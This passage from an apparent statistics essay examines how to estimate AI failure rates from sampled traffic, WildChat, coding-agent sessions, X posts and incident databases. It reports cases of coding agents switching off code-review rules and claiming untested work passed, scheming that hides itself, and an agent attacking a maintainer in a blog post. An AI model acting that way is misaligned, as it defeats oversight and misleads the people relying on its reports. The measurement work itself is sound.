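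OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company also monitors its internal traffic, with layers ranging from automatic probes to human responders. This monitoring is meant to stop incidents before they escalate, not to estimate a failure rate.

A sample also covers only its time window, which for GPT-5.4 ran from 7 to 21 days after release. In the earlier models, the typical category's failure rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. Two weeks of traffic may therefore be a poor guide to a model's average failure rate over several months, even with 700,000 conversations.

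### Conversations that users agreed to publish

Outside researchers cannot sample private ChatGPT traffic. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free ChatGPT access to users who agreed to the release of their conversations.

WildChat is a selected sample, but users agreed to share their conversations in general, so a bad answer did not decide whether a conversation was included, unlike in a log of complaints. Researchers who replay the conversations also discard the old reply and grade a new one. The mix of conversations can still bias the result, because it depends on who wanted free access, what they were willing to make public and what people used chatbots for at the time.

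Sheahan and Carroll tested how well WildChat conversations predict models' failure rates in real use. They took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and graded these for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the resulting rates with those in real use. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. For a true rate of 0.01%, that range runs from about 0.0009% to 0.11%.

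This is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to show that a failure rate is below a limit. Estimates from WildChat also only weakly predict which of two models is better. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, they were right 64% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

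The errors were largest where the mix of use had changed most. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Weighting might correct some of this. If OpenAI published the current mix of topics and conversation lengths, outside researchers could give more weight to the WildChat conversations that resemble today's use, without seeing anyone's private messages. Sheahan and Carroll used the conversations unweighted, so nobody knows how much weighting would help. It would probably help least with agentic work. WildChat contains so little of it that a few conversations would get enormous weights, and capping those weights would shift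 the sample back toward WildChat's original mix.

### Real sessions with coding agents

Public data on coding agents is also becoming available. In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from a public collection and some from their own work. They used a language model to look for two kinds of misbehaviour. One was weakening a check on the agent's work without permission, for example by switching off a rule that someone must review code before it goes live. The other was overselling the work, for example by telling the user that tests had passed when the agent had never run them.

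In the public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of the first kind and 1.8% a severe case of the second. The researchers did not start from complaints or known incidents, so these figures lack the usual upward bias of a failure-triggered log. But the sessions are not a random sample of all coding-agent use, and weights can't be calculated to correct for this because nobody knows the probability that a given session would end up in the data.

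Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from a single user, possibly because that user's instructions had explicit rules about code review. If that user produced only a small share of the sessions, the rate among everyone else is roughly 1%. The 1.9% figure weights every session equally, so the effective sample size formula would not reflect that almost half of the result depends on one person. Resampling whole users instead of single sessions would give an interval that accounts for this dependence.

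Limiting how much one user can contribute would work like trimming and carry the same risk. If many companies give their agents strict review rules, this user represents an important kind of use, and the limit would make the estimate too low. If hardly any do, the limit would bring the estimate closer to the truth. We can't tell from the sessions alone which is the case.

The rate also depends on the denominator. Many sessions involve no review or monitoring, so the agent has no check to evade. If only a third of sessions had such checks, a rate of 1.9% across all sessions would be 5.7% among those where evasion was possible. The 1.9% is also not directly comparable with OpenAI's rates per reply, because a long session gives an agent many chances to misbehave. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a severe failure at each step would have at least one in about 1.9% of 19-step sessions.

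The researchers also warn against using their data to compare models, because people used different models for different tasks. A model that developers trust with unsupervised changes to live software has more opportunities for severe failures than one they use for small edits. To compare models fairly, the researchers would like different agents to replay the same tasks.

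## Public incident reports: weighting without a record of what went unseen

The coding-agent sessions included many without a failure, so the researchers could calculate the share that contained one. Most other public evidence of AI misbehaviour consists only of failures that somebody chose to publish.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) built a large collection of this kind from posts on X. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a user's instructions.

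### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them as irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 or more required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with mundane error a less likely explanation. The researchers found 895 posts that reached this score and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

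Most of the evidence is modest, with 516 of the 698 incidents scoring 5 and only one scoring 8. In that one, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and published a blog post attacking the maintainer who rejected the code.

The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts, where the model's scores matched the human consensus slightly better than the two reviewers' scores matched each other. But 52 posts are too few to measure a small false-alarm rate. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 posts would be false alarms.

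The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To check whether people were simply posting more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this rise with two other counts. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. False alarms are unlikely to explain the difference, because they would grow only as fast as the number of screened posts. If one in every 1,000 screened posts produced a false alarm, there would be about 31 false alarms in the first month and 53 in the last, and the remaining incidents would have risen about eightfold.

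The number of published incidents equals the amount of use times the failure rate times the chance that a failure gets published. Comparing incidents with other posts addresses only the chance of publication. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves about a 2.9-fold increase, which could have occurred at a constant failure rate if the use of AI agents had nearly tripled. Several more autonomous models came out in those months, along with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise.

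The correction for posting volume is also rough. If users discussed scheming as much as before but became more likely to attach a convincing screenshot, the number of incidents would rise faster than the number of posts.

### Too many failures in the record, too few failures recorded

Suppose people run 100 million agent sessions, 0.1% of them fail, and one failure in 1,000 is posted on X. The public record then contains 100 incidents, all of them failures. Using the share of failures in the record as the failure rate would give 100%, which is 1,000 times too high, while dividing the 100 incidents by the 100 million sessions would give 0.0001%, which is 1,000 times too low.

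Shaffer Shane and colleagues are referring to the second error when they write that the true rate is "almost certainly higher than our data suggests". Many users don't post about failures, and professional developers may be unable to share confidential work. Users also can't report what they don't notice, including misbehaviour that an agent successfully conceals, so a collection of scheming incidents consists mainly of cases in which the concealment failed.

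### Why nobody can fit the weights

To fit an intensity model, an analyst needs the histories of unobserved accounts as well as observed ones. Posts on X provide neither a list of the people using AI agents nor any history for those who never post, so the analyst cannot estimate how much a previous failure or a large following raises the chance of a post.

One could instead use all posts about AI as the comparison group. The model would then estimate the chance that a post about AI reports scheming, which gives no information about the sessions that nobody posted about.

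Even correct relative weights would not produce a failure rate. If every record is a failure, the normalised estimate is 100% whatever the weights, trimmed or not. The known-total estimate could work, but it requires the total amount of use and the actual probability that a failure gets published.

The other assumptions fail too. The failure itself prompts the post, which violates sequential ignorability, and failures inside companies that forbid disclosure may have no chance of being published, which violates positivity.

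### Six filters before an incident reaches a database

Public databases gather incidents from a wider range of sources, mainly the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter one:

- Detection: the harm occurs in a form that somebody can detect.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
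- Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The biases at each stage multiply. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can pass all six filters within days. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the lender replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

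The next table uses invented probabilities to show how quickly the filters' effects compound. Each probability is the chance of passing a filter after passing the earlier ones, and the weight is one divided by the chance of passing all six.

| Chance of passing each filter | Chance of passing all six | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 12% | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 64 |
| 0.4 | 0.41% | 244 |
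| 0.3 | 0.07% | 1,370 |

If conspicuous and hidden failures are equally common, but a conspicuous one passes each filter with probability 0.7 and a hidden one with probability 0.3, the database will contain about 161 conspicuous failures for every hidden one.

The largest weights are also the most uncertain. Raising the chance of passing each filter from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the weight from 1,370 to 244, a factor of 5.6, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the weight only from 8.5 to 3.8.

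### What a cap would do to hidden harms

Suppose a database contains 161 conspicuous failures and one hidden failure, and the analyst knows the correct weights: 8.5 for each conspicuous failure and 1,370 for the hidden one. Each kind then accounts for half of the weighted total. The 95th and 99th percentiles of the weights are both 8.5, because the hidden failure makes up only 0.6% of the records. Capping the weights at either percentile lowers the hidden failure's weight to 8.5 and its share of the total from 50% to 0.6%, the same as its share of the raw records.

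The argument for the cap is that the uncapped estimate depends on a single record. About 37% of such databases would contain no hidden failures by chance, and the weighted estimate for that kind would then be zero. The cap makes the estimate steadier by keeping it close to zero in nearly every database. In an estimate of the total number of failures, a cap of 100 amounts to assuming that the database includes at least 1% of the failures of each kind.

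In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. The most common harm to an individual child was sexualisation, often through fake nude images, with 316 cases, while addiction or compulsive use had 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading such counts as rates of harm, because some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, develop in private and rarely produce an event that anyone can report.

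If sexualisation had a weight of 8.5 and compulsive use a weight of 1,370, the estimated totals would be about 2,700 for sexualisation and 108,000 for compulsive use, reversing their ranking. Capping both weights at 8.5 would restore the original order. The true weights are unknown, so neither ranking is reliable, but the capped one would look more reasonable because it matches what people see in the news.

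Real weights can be far larger than these. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the number of American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news articles, had two matching entries for 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of user numbers to put the true number at about 2.4 million, so each entry would represent about 1.2 million conversations.

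That estimate may be much too high. It assumes that chatbots answered badly in about 60% of conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, but OpenAI's figures come from conversations it described as challenging. If OpenAI chose them because models tend to handle them badly, the 60% has the same upward bias as any failure-triggered record. But even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, each entry would stand for 12,000 conversations.

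The same example shows how much the result can depend on how a few large records are counted. For 2025 the database had 12 matching entries, together describing between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Nearly all the cases came from two entries that summarised many conversations. Counting each entry once gives a sixfold increase from 2024 to 2025, while counting every case gives at least a 5,000-fold increase. The estimate based on user numbers rose by a factor of only 1.7.

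### Trends when attention and use both change

Reporting bias cancels out in a comparison of two periods if the chance of publication stays the same, but that chance can change quickly.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents from three public databases with the risks that companies describe to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The data included 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 32% of incidents in 2022 and 74% in the first half of 2026. A count of only the incidents with a matching disclosure would therefore more than double even if the total number of incidents stayed the same.

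Company filings are also a poor substitute for news reports. In their filings, companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. They disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms mainly when these could cost them money. The databases are biased too, since they rely on the media and over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

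In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust for growing use by comparing an index of incidents with an index of use. They built the first from news reports, lawsuits and company disclosures, and the second from user numbers, computation and spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80% over the two years.

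This suggests that AI became more reliable per unit of use, but a fall in reporting could produce the same result. If the chance that a failure was published had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen by 80% with no change in the failure rate. Trout and colleagues note that public interest in AI increases reporting, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. They suspect that growing under-reporting is the larger effect. If so, the ratio exaggerates the improvement. They also warn that their index counts attempts that companies blocked as well as actual harms, and cannot give an absolute rate. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in whether AI risks look insurable.

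The falling ratio is consistent with the rise in scheming incidents on X, because the X study covers a later period and a narrower kind of failure, and compares incidents with the number of posts rather than the amount of use. If Shaffer Shane and colleagues had been able to divide by the number of agent sessions, the increase they found might have shrunk or disappeared.

### Bounds and the E-value

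When the chance of publication is unknown, an analyst can still determine what the records rule out. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends two tools for studying whether more automation leads to more harm, but leaves applying them to later work.

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that can be used when some incidents go unrecorded. Suppose a share s of recorded incidents is of a certain kind, and a fraction ρ of all incidents goes unrecorded. That kind's share of all incidents is lowest, at s(1 − ρ), if none of the unrecorded incidents is of that kind, and highest, at s(1 − ρ) + ρ, if all of them are. The two bounds differ by ρ.

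Sexualisation made up 24% of the recorded incidents involving children. If 10% of all such incidents went unrecorded, the true share would be between 21% and 31%. If half went unrecorded, it would be between 12% and 62%. If incidents passed each of the six filters with probability 0.7, about 88% would go unrecorded and the range would be 3% to 91%. The bounds are therefore useful only when most incidents reach the database.

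Dividing the number of genuine recorded failures by the total amount of use gives a lower bound on the failure rate without any assumption about ρ. Mengesha and colleagues likewise treat database counts as a minimum for the true amount of harm. For most kinds of failure, the lower bound on the rate is close to zero.

The other tool, the E-value, measures how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to explain an association completely. For an observed risk ratio RR, it is

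E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the X study, the share of screened posts that became incidents rose about 2.9-fold, which gives an E-value of about 5.2. A hidden factor could explain the whole rise only if its associations with the later period and with the chance of an incident each had a risk ratio of at least 5.2.

This makes the rise look more robust than it is. The formula is for a common cause, which has to act through two associations. A change in reporting affects the count directly, so the rise could be explained entirely by users becoming 2.9 times as likely to document a failure convincingly. For incident reports, it is more informative to state how much the chance of publication would have to change to explain the rise, and then ask whether that change is plausible.

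Comparing two databases can also help estimate the total number of incidents. If one contains 500 incidents, another contains 400, and 100 appear in both, the second contains a fifth of the first. If the two databases include incidents independently of each other, the second also contains about a fifth of all incidents, so there are about 2,000 in total. Epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the main AI databases probably draw on many of the same news stories. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that neither database could ever include.

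### Linking reports to a developer's logs

A model's developer has much of the information that public reports lack. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note that public databases usually omit sensitive evidence such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. They want developers to keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools, and to share them with investigators on request.

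Logs used to find the causes of incidents could also show how selective public reports are. A developer could match each public report to its session, most easily when the user has posted a link to the chat, and compare the reported sessions with a random sample of all sessions. This requires logs of ordinary sessions as well as incidents.

Suppose a developer has 100 million sessions and finds 10 failures in a random audit of 100,000. That suggests about 10,000 failures in total. If 20 public reports match sessions in the log, about one failure in 500 gets published. The audit is small, so the true figure could be from about one in 240 to one in 920. If the number of reports later doubles, the developer can estimate that failures have doubled only if the chance of publication has not changed. Without another audit, that chance is an assumption, like the sensitivity parameter in the arthritis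 study.

User reports sent privately to the developer allow a similar comparison, without the filters that come after disclosure. At Pinterest, such reports only weakly tracked the rates measured by sampling. For AI models, Trout and colleagues make a much cruder comparison. They combined notices that OpenAI received under an EU law with the company's own moderation measures and its reports to a child-protection organisation. From 2024 to 2025, the combined figure grew 5.1-fold, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold.

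Those two figures are too close to show whether ChatGPT became safer. Better detection would raise the number of moderation measures even if users' behaviour and the model stayed the same. The comparison also concerns growth, so it doesn't measure what share of harmful conversations users report. OpenAI would have to grade a random sample of conversations for the same harms that users report, then check which failures led to a report, to learn that share.

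### Mandatory reports need totals

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required certain companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was active within 30 seconds of the impact, if the crash meets set criteria such as an airbag deployment or a hospital admission. If companies comply, each such crash has a probability of nearly 1 of entering the record, so there are no large weights to trim.

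Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that autonomous vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

The mileage is the weak point, because companies do not have to report it in the same way. For 2025, the researchers extrapolated from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, by averaging two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The crash rate would be about 4.4 per million miles with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher. The rate falls in either case, but by an uncertain amount.

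Reporting duties specific to AI are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues summarised them as of May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
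| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure required |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A few frontier developers | Similar to California | No public disclosure required |

The researchers found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. In the EU, no authority has to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

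These duties cover incidents, not total use, so even a regulator who received every required report could not calculate a failure rate from the reports alone. The EU also requires providers to monitor their systems after release and analyse the data, but it does not specify a method. Regulators could use that monitoring to collect totals, such as the number of sessions for each type of use, grouped by the same categories as the incident reports.

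Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents in the United States, along with a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. The voluntary database could reveal failures that companies now keep quiet. But people would still choose which failures to submit, so its counts would need the same correction as posts on X. Mandatory disclosure would remove that choice for severe incidents, but less severe failures would be included only if somebody reported them voluntarily.
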